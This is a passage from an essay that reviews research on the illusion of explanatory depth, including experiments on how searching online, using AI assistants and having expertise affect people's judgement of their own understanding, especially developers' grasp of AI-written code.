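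People who search the internet for explanations may feel better able to explain those topics because they have actually learned more, either by reading more or by paying closer attention. To test whether reading more explains this confidence, Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, compared people who searched for explanations with people who read the same explanations without searching. The searchers still rated their ability to explain more highly. But they may remember a page better because they found it themselves, which only a test of knowledge can settle.

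In one experiment from Ward's *People mistake the internet's knowledge for their own* (2021), people took a general knowledge quiz with or without Google and then saw the correct answers. They predicted their scores on a second quiz that everyone would take without Google, and then took it. Those who had used Google on the first quiz predicted higher scores than the others but did no better (PsyPost, *People attribute information they found online to their own memory*).

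This is stronger evidence than the rating studies provide because it compares people's predictions with their actual scores. It also suggests that the error may arise because people who have just done well on a quiz with Google's help predict their next score from that result without allowing for the help.

Other people's knowledge seems to have a similar effect. Zemla and Corral report that, in a 2016 study by Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb, people believed they understood something better when they heard that scientists understood it. In later work cited by Gaviria and Corredor, people overrated their knowledge of public policies more when they thought others in their community understood the topic well. The other people's knowledge explained nothing to the participants in either case. To count against this account, an experiment would have to show that ratings rise just as much when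 people know they can't reach the expert or look up the answer.

The engineer working on the payment function has several sources of this kind. The coding agent will explain any line she selects at a keystroke, the library's documentation is online, and a colleague may already have commented that the change looks fine. She might naturally feel that she understands the function when she only has a reliable way of finding out about it, though no experiment described here tests this. Being able to find out is enough for many purposes, provided she does so before the code fails.

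### Judging one's own work with AI

People may find it even harder to separate an AI assistant's contribution from their own than a search engine's, because the assistant can do the whole task rather than only supply information. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, asked 246 people to solve 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test with AI help and to estimate their own scores. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) reports that participants in this study scored about 3 points above the norm for these problems but overestimated their scores by about 4 points, which is a bias of 0.20 as a share of the 20 problems.

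This first study can't show that AI caused the overestimates, since people often overestimate their scores without it. A second study, with 452 people, included a group that worked without AI. PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* reports that the people with AI scored higher than those without it but still overestimated their scores, even when they could earn a bonus for an accurate estimate. So the error was probably not just carelessness or boasting. High and low scorers overestimated by about the same amount, unlike in the Dunning-Kruger effect. Aalto University's statement on the research, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, says that people who knew more about AI were more overconfident.

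These participants were judging a score that they and the AI had produced together. A person can misjudge how often ChatGPT gets a logic problem right without misjudging her own grasp of logic. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* proposes that the two are linked because people judge their competence partly by their output. This works fairly well without AI, because a beginner's essay usually reads like the work of a beginner. But a beginner who uses AI can hand in an essay that looks like an expert's, so its quality is no longer good evidence of what she knows. The paper does not test this model with a new experiment.

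A more important question for engineers is whether using AI inflates people's estimates of what they can do without it. The best available evidence comes from *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) and is mostly reassuring. In this preregistered experiment, 704 people practised arithmetic with fractions and then took a test without help. Some practised alone, while others had an AI assistant that offered guidance and gave the full answer only if they asked for it. On average, people who had practised with AI underestimated their test scores by 0.53 items, and those who had practised alone underestimated theirs by 0.93. The difference is in the direction one would expect if AI raised people's opinion of themselves, but it was not statistically significant, and neither group was overconfident.

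Fraction problems are a limited test of the illusion of explanatory depth because solving them is a procedure, and people don't seem to overrate their knowledge of common procedures. Maier and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which high-school students practised mathematics with unrestricted access to ChatGPT. These students did better than others during practice but worse in the exam that followed, and they did not recognise the decline. The results may differ because the assistant in the fractions experiment left people to do much of the work unless they asked it not to.

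*Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) also compared three ways for students to work with a language model. Students' perceived understanding came closest to their actual understanding when they had to write explanations for their future selves, though this took more mental effort. Guided hints produced the largest learning gains, so the design that teaches students the most does not necessarily give them the most accurate view of what they have learned.

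*The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports three preregistered studies of a related kind of misjudgement, with 2,691 participants. People used AI on simple tasks more often than a separate group predicted for themselves. AI saved them no significant amount of time, and people who worked alone reported less mental effort. After using AI, people misjudged its time savings more. These results show that people can misread their own experience of working with AI even on easy tasks, though the studies did not measure understanding.

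*A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) reports small to moderate declines in how accurately people judge themselves when they routinely hand work to AI and seldom evaluate the result. It also describes the work shifting from creating something to deciding whether a finished version is acceptable, which can lead people to settle for anything plausible. These findings summarize many different studies, and people who rely heavily on AI may have differed from others to begin with.

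*Generative AI and Perceived Competence Bias* (Fisman and Wang, 2026) describes a field experiment that could separate the effect of AI from the effect of help in general. Participants are randomly assigned to work with AI, to work with another person, or to a control group. If both kinds of help raised people's opinion of their own competence equally, the cause would be collaboration rather than anything particular to AI. The registration was written before the experiment, so it contains no results.

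The output cue is certainly available to the engineer. If she asked the agent for the payment function and it passed its tests on the first run, she has a working feature with her name on the change. She may or may not take that success as evidence of her own understanding, and the experiments on logic problems and fractions give reasons to expect either.

### Feeling that one ought to know

None of these cues fully explains why people overrate their understanding of some topics more than others. Gaviria and Corredor propose that people partly report what they feel they should know. In studies published in 2021, they measured how socially desirable it was to understand various topics by asking how important the knowledge was and how embarrassing it would be to lack it. The illusion was larger for more desirable topics, even after the researchers controlled for familiarity and for people's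 general tendency to think well of themselves. For example, people overrated their understanding of how inflation works more than their understanding of how the stock market works.

Their 2024 study with the eight Colombian events was partly an attempt to repeat this, and it failed. Students lowered their ratings by about 0.95 of a point after explaining an event from the more desirable set and by about 1.03 after explaining one from the less desirable set. The drop also wasn't significantly associated with how desirable each student considered the knowledge.

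The failed repetition weakens the social desirability explanation less than it first appears to, because the two sets of events differed little in desirability. Students rated them 4.76 and 4.26 on average on a seven-point scale, and relative to the spread of answers, that gap was well under half the size of the gap in the earlier research. Students also rated desirability after writing their explanations, so a student who had struggled could have decided that the event wasn't very important. Still, the original finding and the failed repetition both come from the same researchers, which makes social desirability one of the less secure explanations.

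Other research gives it some indirect support. Gaviria and Corredor cite experiments in which people overrated the quality of their arguments more on policy issues that mattered to them, and others in which people overestimated their knowledge of a topic after hearing that it belonged to their area of expertise. The second kind is particularly useful because it can change what people think they ought to know without changing the topic or their knowledge of it.

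A software team creates a similar expectation when it makes someone the reviewer for payments. She is supposed to understand changes to that part of the system and might be embarrassed to ask how a retry loop works, so the cue is probably present whoever wrote the code. AI authorship could weaken the cue, since few people would be ashamed of not knowing why an agent chose a particular approach. It could also strengthen the cue if she asked for the code and her colleagues therefore expect her to explain it.

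## Whether expertise protects engineers and scientists

A reviewer whose team treats her as its payments expert may really be one. Her training should have replaced vague impressions with knowledge of mechanisms and made her practise explaining them in exams, design reviews and arguments with colleagues. Each failed explanation would have taught her about the limits of her knowledge. If training mostly works this way, engineers should overrate their understanding less in their own field than other people do.

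Expertise could also make the illusion worse. People may remember having mastered a subject long after they have forgotten the details, and a degree or job title keeps reminding them of that mastery. If so, they would overrate their understanding most in the subjects they once studied hardest.

An expert can have a larger illusion of understanding than a novice and still be the better source. Suppose that, on the day of her thermodynamics exam, an engineer rates her understanding of heat engines at 0.85 on the 0-to-1 scale and scores 0.80 on a test, a bias of 0.05. Ten years later she still rates herself at 0.80 but scores 0.50 on the same test, so her bias has grown to 0.30. A colleague who never studied the subject rates himself at 0.30 and scores 0.20, a bias of 0.10. Her bias is now three times his, but she still knows far more about heat engines, and anyone who used their self-ratings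 to decide whom to ask would choose her.

### Graduates and their own subjects

In *The Curse of Expertise*, Matthew Fisher and Frank Keil tested the two predictions. They distinguished passive expertise, which people have in topics merely familiar to them, from expertise gained through concentrated study. In general, expertise made people more confident that they could explain a wide variety of phenomena, but when they wrote full explanations, they were surprised by how limited their understanding was.

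In the first experiment, which covered familiar topics, the illusion depended on education, and people with more education accurately judged how well they could explain the topics. The second experiment covered the subject each person had majored in at college, and here the more educated people also showed the illusion. Education therefore seems to help people judge their understanding of what they have picked up informally, but not of what they were formally taught.

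Ratings can fall just because people give them twice, but that can't easily explain this contrast, since it should also have lowered educated people's ratings for familiar topics. The kind of topic may matter more, because a question from a chemistry degree probably involves more levels of explanation than an everyday one and so is harder to explain fully. The fairest comparison is between graduates of different subjects who rate the same topics, because each topic then has both expert and novice raters.

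Fisher and Keil's third experiment examined the cause, and they concluded that people fail to recognise how much detail they have forgotten. A student who learns how a transistor amplifies a signal may remember the vocabulary and the outline for decades but forget the steps in between. The outline still comes to mind easily, and she has no reason to look for the missing steps until someone asks for them. This would also explain why educated people did better on familiar topics, since they had never mastered the details and so had no fuller understanding to remember.

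Graduates could also show this pattern because they feel they ought to know their subject. A chemistry graduate, for example, might be embarrassed not to understand chemistry. If forgetting is the cause, graduates should judge their own understanding accurately just after their final exams and less accurately as the years pass, whereas embarrassment should produce the illusion by graduation day.

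How well graduates can stand in for working engineers also depends on how recently they have used their subject. Someone who studied a subject at college may not have used it since, whereas an engineer who maintains a payments system works on it every week and finds out when she is wrong. The cycling experts, who mostly drew their bicycles correctly, were more like the engineer, although *Understanding, fast and shallow* cites the cycling study alongside *The Curse of Expertise* as evidence that expert adults show the illusion.

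However, engineers don't use everything they know every week. The same engineer may have learned years ago how her database keeps two simultaneous transactions apart, and relied on it since without thinking about it. On that subject she is more like the graduate. The experiments on college majors therefore give more reason to doubt her rating of her understanding of the database than of the code she repaired on Tuesday.

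### Why scientists might share the illusion

Ylikoski argues that scientists are prone to the illusion even though explaining things is part of their job. He presents his claims as testable hypotheses and says that he found little direct evidence for or against them.

His first reason is that scientists think with the same minds as everyone else. He adds that their institutions give explanations surprisingly little attention. Journals have guidelines for presenting data and methods but not explanations, which authors often leave vague in the discussion section. Students receive no formal instruction in judging explanations. Unlike the participants in the zipper experiments, a researcher at the edge of her field has no expert answer to compare with her own.

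Several of the possible causes he lists apply to engineers too. People look for explanations when something surprises them, so they don't test their understanding of a system that behaves as expected. They may gather facts about what led up to an event without working out which of them explain it. They may also confuse understanding a model with understanding the thing it represents. An engineer who has spent months learning to simulate a bridge has achieved something real, but she shows that she understands the bridge itself by predicting how it will behave and intervening successfully.

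Ylikoski allows that some of these causes might make scientists underrate their understanding rather than overrate it. He recommends making explanations more explicit. Rewriting an explanation as a deductive argument forces its author to state unstated assumptions, but it would not catch a circular explanation such as "the service was slow because requests took too long", which is logically valid. He also recommends asking contrastive questions, which specify an alternative. "Why did the service fail at noon rather than at midnight?" is harder to answer vaguely than "Why did the service fail?"

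Observations of scientists at work give his argument some support. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, draws on studies in which cognitive scientists observed laboratories as anthropologists might. The scientists they observed had more refined theories than laypeople do, but covered the gaps in them with rough summaries and often relied on hunches and loose analogies. Inconsistencies could survive until someone followed two lines of reasoning far enough to see that they conflicted. The laboratories nevertheless made major discoveries.

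Keil attributes scientists' success to the division of labour. Most people who use brain scanners in cognitive research have only a modest grasp of how the signals become images, and they defer to those who understand the physics and computation. A molecular biologist may depend on specialists in crystallography and bioinformatics, who in turn rely on other specialists. Scientists also have to judge whom to trust and when a matter is simple enough that they don't need an expert.

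By this account, gaps in knowledge are normal and often harmless. Few engineers could explain the compiler they use every day, and they don't need to. The illusion begins when a person counts a specialist's understanding as her own. Ylikoski sees a further danger in judging how much specialists themselves understand. A scientist can't feel whether somebody else understands, and often can't test it, so she relies on reputation. Since scientists gain from seeming to know a lot, she may overestimate what the whole community understands.

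AI tools might now take the specialist's place. *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) describes four roles that scientists imagine for them. An "Oracle" would read and summarise the literature, a "Surrogate" would generate data in place of human participants or costly measurements, a "Quant" would analyse datasets too large or complex for people, and an "Arbiter" would help review papers. Research often seems objective, requires deliberation and comes with a heavy workload, and Messeri and Crockett cite experiments in which people were more willing to trust AI when a task had any of these features.

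They argue that scientists who trust such tools as partners may believe they understand more than they do. Besides the illusion of explanatory depth, they warn of an illusion of exploratory breadth, in which researchers think they are considering every testable hypothesis but consider only those their tools can test. In a third illusion, researchers believe a tool has no point of view, although it reflects those of its developers and its training data. They argue that better models would not remove these risks and that a more convincing collaborator might make them worse.

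In the article, Messeri and Crockett argue that AI poses risks to research, but they do not report an experiment or oppose all use of AI in research. Evidence that people trust AI on objective tasks supports the first step of their argument. Testing the next step, that this trust makes scientists overrate their own understanding, requires comparing what scientists claim to understand with what they can explain, with and without AI tools.

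### Incomplete explanations and illusory ones

Keil returned to the subject in April 2026 with Richard Shiffrin and the statistician Stephen Stigler. In *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, they argue that most scientists believe they understand more than they do, and that models strengthen this illusion when they predict well.

Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil give the example of a question Samuel Pepys asked Isaac Newton in 1693: which is most likely, at least one six from six dice, at least two from twelve, or at least three from eighteen? The chance of no sixes from six dice is (5/6)⁶, or 0.335, so the first probability is 0.665. The other two are 0.619 and 0.597. Newton calculated correctly that the first was the most likely, but according to Shiffrin and colleagues, his explanation in words would have produced wrong answers for slightly different versions of the problem.

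Most of their case concerns linear regression, the method of fitting a straight line to data, which most scientists use and believe they understand. Its results can mislead people who have done every calculation properly. Canadian figures from the 1970s show one way this happens. French-speaking families had more children than English-speaking ones in Quebec (1.80 against 1.64) and in the other provinces taken together (2.14 against 1.97), but fewer in Canada as a whole (1.85 against 1.95). The order reversed because families in both language groups were smaller in Quebec, where 85% of the French-speaking families lived, compared with 6% of the English-speaking ones. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined.

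Such examples show that good scientists can calculate without being able to explain, but an illusion also requires them to think that they can explain. For evidence that they do, the essay relies largely on its authors' experience that even highly trained researchers overrate their grasp of regression. Aircraft design is a less helpful example, because scientists who build successful mathematical models of wings admit that they can't fully explain how the wings work, and manufacturers still test designs in wind tunnels. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil acknowledge that it is unclear whether these scientists believe they understand fully.

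In a September reply, *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, the psychologist Daniel Heck (2026) argues that all explanations are incomplete, so incompleteness alone should not count as an illusion. He would keep the word for narrower failings, such as ignoring evidence against an explanation or not realising how limited its scope is.

His distinction fits the experiments on household devices. A woman who says she knows what the pins in a lock do but not how the springs work can explain the lock only partly, and she knows it. She would be under an illusion only if she thought she could explain the springs as well. Likewise, the wing designers who admit what they can't explain are not under an illusion, even though their understanding is incomplete.

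Heck also thinks scientists already have tools for finding their illusions. Preregistration makes it harder to forget a failed prediction or to believe afterwards that one expected the result. It can also reveal missing steps in the reasoning before the experiment starts. Formal models help because writing equations requires researchers to state assumptions they could leave unstated in a verbal theory, and because the models make precise predictions that can turn out to be wrong.

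The two sides disagree less about models than they seem to. Heck accepts that a model can fit the data well without being valid, and wants researchers to test models under new conditions. Newton's explanation would have failed such a test, because it broke down when the problem changed slightly. A model that nobody tests beyond the original data can support the illusion that *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* describes. But Heck offers no measurements showing that scientists who preregister or build formal models judge their own understanding more accurately, and Ylikoski's remedies are equally untested in this respect.

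### What developers remembered of their own code

Studies of software developers from before AI assistants offer more measurements, but few address the most relevant question, which is how well developers understand code they wrote themselves. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports that none of 95 code comprehension experiments in an earlier survey measured this. Computing education researchers did question students about their own programs, but the main evidence on developers outside education comes from Jacob Krüger and his colleagues.

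In their first study, *Do You Remember This Source Code?* (2018), Krüger, Wiemann and colleagues surveyed developers from ten open-source projects. They invited 722 developers to name a file they had worked on and rate how well they knew it without looking at it. They received 78 responses and analysed 60. The scale ran from 1 (barely knowing the file's purpose) through 5 (knowing its purpose and use) to 9 (also knowing its structure). A developer who knew only a file's purpose and use therefore had no reason to choose a rating much above 5.

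The survey tested whether familiarity with code follows the forgetting curve that the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus proposed in the nineteenth century:

R = e^(−t/s)

R is the share of knowledge that remains, t is the number of days since the person last studied the material, and s is the strength of the memory. If s is 60, a developer retains half of her knowledge after about 42 days, 37% after 60 days and 14% after 120. The curve fitted the developers' ratings well once the researchers set aside cases in which other factors, such as repeated edits, distorted it. Developers also rated their familiarity higher if they had edited the file more often or written more of it, and these correlations were moderate to strong. Keeping track of other people's changes to the file had no detectable effect on the ratings.

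These results complicate the explanation based on forgetting, because developers evidently lower their ratings as time passes. They may still lower them too little, but the survey can't show whether they do, because nobody tested whether a developer who chose a 7 knew more about the file than one who chose a 4.

Krüger and colleagues checked developers' answers about two facts, the length of the file and the date of their last edit. In 14 cases the answer was badly wrong, typically by more than 100%, and the researchers excluded those responses in case the person was careless or had a different file in mind. That was sensible for fitting a curve, but it may also have removed developers who remembered little and rated themselves highly. Respondents also chose their own file, so they could have picked one they remembered well.

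Krüger's next study, *What Developers (Care to) Recall* (2020), did test what developers knew. Krüger and Hebig interviewed 17 experienced developers, each about a system they had worked on, for between one and two and a half hours. The developers could not look at their code. They first rated from 0 to 100% how well they still knew the system, its architecture, its code and one particular file. They then answered three groups of questions, first on the architecture, which they began by drawing, then on the system's history and context, and finally on the code itself. They repeated their ratings after each group. At the end, the interviewer and developer compared the answers with the actual system.

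The developers' ratings fell as they reflected on their systems, although Krüger and Hebig had allowed that reflection might bring back forgotten details and raise the ratings. The result closely resembles the one for zippers and locks, even though these developers were experienced and were judging systems they had worked on themselves.

As in the early experiments on household objects, no control group repeated the ratings without answering the questions in between, so repetition or a general loss of confidence may explain some of the fall. The study included only 17 developers, each with a different system, so it can show that the pattern occurs among professionals but can't reliably estimate its size.

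The interviews also suggest that developers are better at recalling the kinds of knowledge they think important. They considered the architecture and the intent of the code most important to remember. However, Krüger and Hebig asked about importance after the memory questions, to keep developers from concentrating on whatever they had just called important. Struggling to answer may therefore have affected the ratings of importance, as it may have affected the Colombian students' ratings of desirability. If the pattern is real, an engineer who rates her knowledge of a system highly could be right about its overall design and wrong about the details of one function.

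### Claiming to understand a piece of code

Scalabrino and colleagues also compared what people claimed to understand with what they could answer, using code that participants had not necessarily seen before. *On Behavioral Alignment of Model-Code and Human-Code Understandability via Behavioral Proxies* (2026) describes their experiment with 63 people, ranging from undergraduates to professional developers. After reading a short piece of code, each person declared either "I understood the method" or "I cannot understand the method". The researchers also gave them questions to check their understanding.

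The number of mistaken claims depends on how many correct answers count as understanding, which is a choice, as it is when converting ratings into marks. Even a perfect score may not prove understanding. *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (2021) calls it debatable whether such questions measure full understanding, and points out that people can complete some programming tasks mechanically, such as moving a few lines into a separate function without knowing what those lines do.

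People's claims can also change when their understanding doesn't. In *The Mind Is a Powerful Place* (2020), showing people a comprehensibility score for a piece of code strongly affected their own ratings of it, but not how well they performed. They rated the code, not their own grasp of it, though a reviewer might easily confuse the two.

Professional experience may offer little protection against being influenced by how a task is described. *Anchoring Code Understandability Evaluations Through Task Descriptions* (2022) reports on 206 students and 50 professional developers who rated how hard pieces of code were to understand. The task description shifted their ratings about two-fifths as much as the code's difficulty did (coefficients of 0.165 and 0.418). Students and professionals gave identical or nearly identical median ratings to the same code when given the same description. The professionals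 may still have understood the code better, since two people can agree that a function is hard when only one of them can explain it.

The older studies do not show whether experienced developers judge their own understanding more accurately than beginners. They show that developers' ratings respond to factors that plausibly affect knowledge, such as time and repeated edits, but also to irrelevant ones, such as a number displayed beside the code. Such ratings can still partly track actual understanding. In later work with AI tools, *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found that people who rated their understanding of their code higher also tended to score higher on questions about it.

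## Self-rated and tested understanding of AI-written code

To find out whether engineers misjudge their understanding of AI-written code, researchers need to ask them how well they understand it and then test them. Julian Oertel, Jil Klünder and Regina Hebig did both in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*. Their participants also wrote a program without AI, which provides a baseline for the ratings of AI-assisted code.

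### Finding faults in familiar and unfamiliar code

The 35 participants were students, university staff and professional developers who knew at least basic Java. Each received three small problems: removing the last line break from a piece of text, converting percentages into grades, and calculating invoices for different types of customer. They solved one problem alone, solved another with a chat model, and only read the description of the third. Oertel and colleagues varied which problem went with which condition. Participants had to revise their programs until they passed the researchers' tests, so everyone finished with two working programs.

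Participants thought the study was about code quality and efficiency. The researchers concealed its purpose because people who expect a test might study their code more closely than usual. After programming, participants rated how well they understood each of their two programs on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers then planted four faults in each program and five in a ready-made solution to the third problem, and asked participants to find them without any other resources.

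The faults changed what the code did without stopping it from compiling. Some reversed a condition, for example, and others changed a number by one. In a grade calculator, a fault like this might fail a student who scored exactly 50% when the description says that 50% is a pass. The faulty line looks normal, so a reader who doesn't remember the original has to work out what happens at the boundary. Finding such faults is a reasonable demonstration test of mechanistic understanding.

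| | Self-written | AI-assisted | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Modelled time per fault found | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |
| Correct lines wrongly marked as faults | 3 | 4 | 17 |
| Found faults that people put down to memory | 59.3% | 34.3% | – |
| Mean self-rating (1 to 5) | 4.73 | 4.27 | Not asked |

Participants found 12 more faults in total in their self-written programs than in their AI-assisted ones, about one extra for every three people. They also took about 22% less time per fault in their own programs, though this estimate is imprecise (95% interval: 1% to 38%). They did better on AI-assisted code than on unseen code, so they had learned something about it by writing prompts and checking the answers.

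Time per fault is a flawed measure of understanding because someone who stops early can score better than someone who finds every fault. A person who finds two of four faults in 40 seconds and then stops averages 20 seconds per fault, while a person who finds all four in two minutes averages 30, even though most teams would rather have the second person check their code.

The chat model cut the average programming time from almost 25 minutes to about 14 and a half, and people spent only 30 seconds longer looking for faults in the AI-assisted program. For programs this small, the time saved is worth it unless the missed faults matter.

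Some of the advantage of self-written code came from memory. A person who remembers that a line used to contain a plus sign can spot a planted minus sign without knowing why the plus sign was there. The test took place in the same session as the programming. After six months, people might have forgotten much of what they wrote, and the advantage could be smaller.

### How the ratings compare with the results

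Ratings from only 33 of the 35 people were usable because of problems with the interview recordings. Of these 33 people, 24 rated their understanding of their self-written program a 5, and the other nine rated it a 4. For the AI-assisted program, 17 people gave a 5, ten gave a 4, five gave a 3 and one gave a 1. On average, people correctly rated their understanding of the AI-assisted program lower.

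Eighteen people gave both programs the same rating, 12 rated their self-written program higher, and 3 rated the AI-assisted one higher. Nobody rated their self-written program below 4, so the three who rated the AI-assisted program higher must have given it a 5 and their self-written program a 4. The other 14 people who gave the AI-assisted program a 5 therefore gave both programs the top rating. These 14 make up most of the 18, and they had no room on the scale to express a difference, so their equal ratings don't show that they overlooked the one the test later revealed. If the scale had come with examples of what a 5 requires, like the crossbow pictures in the early experiments, some of the 14 might have given two different ratings.

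Some of the 18 who rated both programs the same may also have been right. An average difference of a third of a fault doesn't mean that every participant understood the AI-assisted program less well, and many could have found the same number of faults in both. Checking this would require comparing each person's two ratings with their two test results, which the paper does not do. Of the 15 people who rated the programs differently, 12 ranked them in the same order as the average test results and 3 ranked them the other way. If each were equally likely to favour either program, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time.

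Oertel and colleagues also found that each extra rating point went with 19.6% less time to find each fault. For example, if a person who chose 4 needed 42 seconds to find a fault, one who chose 5 would be expected to need about 34. The estimate is adjusted for AI use, professional experience and self-rated programming skill. The interval is again wide, from about 1% to 35% less time.

People tended to be faster on programs they rated higher, which supports the resolution of the ratings. But the analysis pools 66 ratings, two from each person, so it can't separate how well people knew how their understanding compared with other participants' from how well they knew which of their two programs they understood better.

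Participants' ratings of their general programming proficiency were at least as informative. They gave these ratings before the experiment, on a scale from 1 to 5, and each extra point went with 34% less time per fault in the same analysis. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because people may have spread their answers more widely on one scale than on the other. Still, a person's rating of how well they understand a particular program may be informative in large part because it reflects how good a programmer they are.

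The times can't show whether people who gave a rating of 5 rated themselves too highly, because that rating doesn't correspond to any particular number of seconds.

The share of faults found can at least be compared with the ratings once these are converted to a scale from 0 to 1. The average ratings are then 0.93 for self-written code and 0.82 for AI-assisted code. People found 0.885 and 0.80 of the faults, respectively, so the bias would be about 0.05 and 0.02. Subtler faults would have made the bias larger, so these small values don't establish that self-judgement was nearly perfect.

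Comparing the two kinds of program is safer, since the researchers tried to plant similar faults in similar solutions. For AI-assisted code, ratings were 0.11 lower and the share of faults found was 0.09 lower, so there is no sign that people overrated their understanding of it more than their understanding of their own code. The top of the scale limited ratings of self-written programs more often, so it is unlikely to have hidden such an effect. But with so few people and only four faults per program, the researchers could have missed a moderate difference in bias.

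### Good cues and later doubts

People in this experiment may have had better evidence for their ratings than the general feeling of ease that could mislead a reviewer. Ten said they had checked the generated code only superficially, and one of them described the process as "tests pass, zap, done". Someone who remembers pasting in an answer has good reason to rate her understanding a 3, even if she has never tried to explain the program.

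People also found faults more slowly when more of their finished program came from the model's answers, and when they had copied more of the task description into their prompts. These analyses were exploratory, and weaker programmers may have relied on the model more to begin with.

After the fault-finding, the researchers told participants which faults they had missed, revealed the purpose of the study and asked about generated code in general. Everyone agreed that they understand generated code less well than code they write themselves. Nine said their understanding of it is usually weak and that it feels more like somebody else's code.

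Despite this unanimous answer, the 18 people with equal ratings may still have been right, because they had rated two short programs and the later question was about generated code of any size. Three people saw little or no difference for programs this small but expected one for larger programs. Participants had also just learned what the researchers were investigating, which Oertel and colleagues acknowledge may have influenced their answers. One participant said that human-written code is usually easier to understand and gave the unseen program as an example, but a model had written that program too.

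### Working programs, weaker understanding

Three other experiments tested people's understanding after they used AI and recorded some of their judgements of that understanding. Each tested understanding of something different, which matters because a person can understand her new function without understanding the library it calls or the application it belongs to.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied how 52 people, mostly professional or freelance developers, learned an unfamiliar Python library for running several operations at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks. Half had an AI assistant based on GPT-4o that could write complete solutions on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

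The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, which Shen and Tamkin describe as a 17% difference, and did not finish the tasks significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. People without AI had run into more errors while programming and had to fix them themselves, which probably gave them useful practice. The quiz covered the library rather than each person's program, so it shows that people learned less with AI but does not measure how well they understood the code they had just produced.

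Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) instead asked whether people came to understand an existing application by adding to it. Fifteen graduate students each added two features to a web application of 3,818 lines, the first without AI and the second with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Their code passed an average of 7.2 of the 13 automated tests with Copilot and 4.2 without it. Their scores on questions about the application barely changed, averaging 7.27 out of 15 with Copilot and 7.86 without it.

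One student passed all 13 tests with Copilot but scored only 5 out of 15 on the comprehension questions. Another passed nine tests but earned none of the four points for predicting the effect of removing part of the code. Across the group, those who passed more tests did not tend to score higher on comprehension. The correlation was −0.29, but with 15 people it could easily have arisen by chance.

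All the students used Copilot on the second task, when they already knew the application from the first. That should have raised their comprehension scores, although tiredness could have lowered them. The study shows that a student can produce code that passes every test while knowing little about the application around it, but because the task order was fixed, it doesn't show that Copilot harmed understanding.

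In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Nishant Balepur and colleagues had 54 computer science students build a website for a variant of noughts and crosses and answer questions about their own code. Some had a coding agent that edited their files directly and could write the whole program. The others had a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets that the students had to adapt themselves.

The students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements. Everyone then answered 12 multiple-choice questions without access to their files, except for any snippets shown in the questions.

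| What the questions asked | Agent | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which names and elements are in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this part for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this part changed? | 74% | 75% |

Guessing between the two snippets would give 50%, so the agent group did only slightly better than chance at recognising their own code. This shows that they hadn't looked at it closely, but not that they couldn't explain how it worked, because both snippets did the same thing.

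The two groups did equally well on the questions about the effects of a change, which come closest to testing mechanistic understanding. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with an agent can still learn how their website behaves. Scores were about 75%, so it isn't obvious that the questions were too easy. But each student answered at most three of them, too few to compare the groups precisely. The agent group did worse on the questions about purpose, which shows that functional understanding can suffer too, at least for individual parts of a program.

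Students then had to add features to their websites with only the chatbot to help. The agent group started with more complete programs but did not do significantly better. In the researchers' statistical model, the advantage of a better starting program and the disadvantage of weaker comprehension roughly cancelled out. An organisation that looked only at the first task would have missed the disadvantage.

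According to Oertel and colleagues' summary, *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding* (Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a smaller controlled study, found no major differences in comprehension among 21 people working with or without AI. But it also found that developers who let the AI steer their work did well only while they had it, and struggled to answer questions about the code and to apply what they had learned to new tasks.

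These results may differ because the researchers tested different things. AI users did worse when asked about a new library or a program that AI had largely written for them. The two studies that found no clear difference asked people to change an existing, unfamiliar codebase, which they had to explore whether or not they had AI. But those two studies were also the smallest, so they could have missed a real difference.

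### Different ways of using the same tool

How much people learned depended heavily on how they used AI. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the four people who delegated all the coding to the assistant averaged 39% on the quiz. Two others also had it generate the code but then asked questions to check their understanding, and averaged 86%. Someone who saw only their finished programs would have had little reason to expect this difference.

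Among the students using Copilot, those with higher comprehension scores went back an average of 10.8 times to read code they had written or pasted, compared with 2.3 times for the rest. Similarly, students who accepted the agent's edits one file at a time averaged 78% on the questions about their websites, while those who accepted edits by sending another prompt averaged 62%. But the students who accepted edits file by file had also done better on a test of web programming beforehand. People who understand more may be more inclined to check, so these studies can't show that checking improved understanding.

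Having asked AI to explain a project is weak evidence that a person could explain it themselves. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, six students asked the agent to explain their project, and they averaged 64% on the questions, slightly less than students who pasted in the task requirements. Perhaps they asked because they were already confused, or perhaps they read the explanation without working through it.

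### Whether people noticed the difference

Most of the self-judgements in these experiments differed between groups in the same direction as the test results. Shen and Tamkin asked participants to rate their learning on a seven-point scale. The group without AI scored higher on the quiz and also gave higher ratings. This compares group averages, so it can't show whether the people who rated their learning highest had learned the most.

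Qiao and colleagues did not collect numerical ratings of understanding, but in a survey ten of their 15 students said Copilot had not helped them understand the application. The student who passed every test but scored 5 out of 15 said it had helped "just a little bit, not much". Another, who passed eight tests and scored 4.5 out of 15, admitted not fully understanding the code that went into the files.

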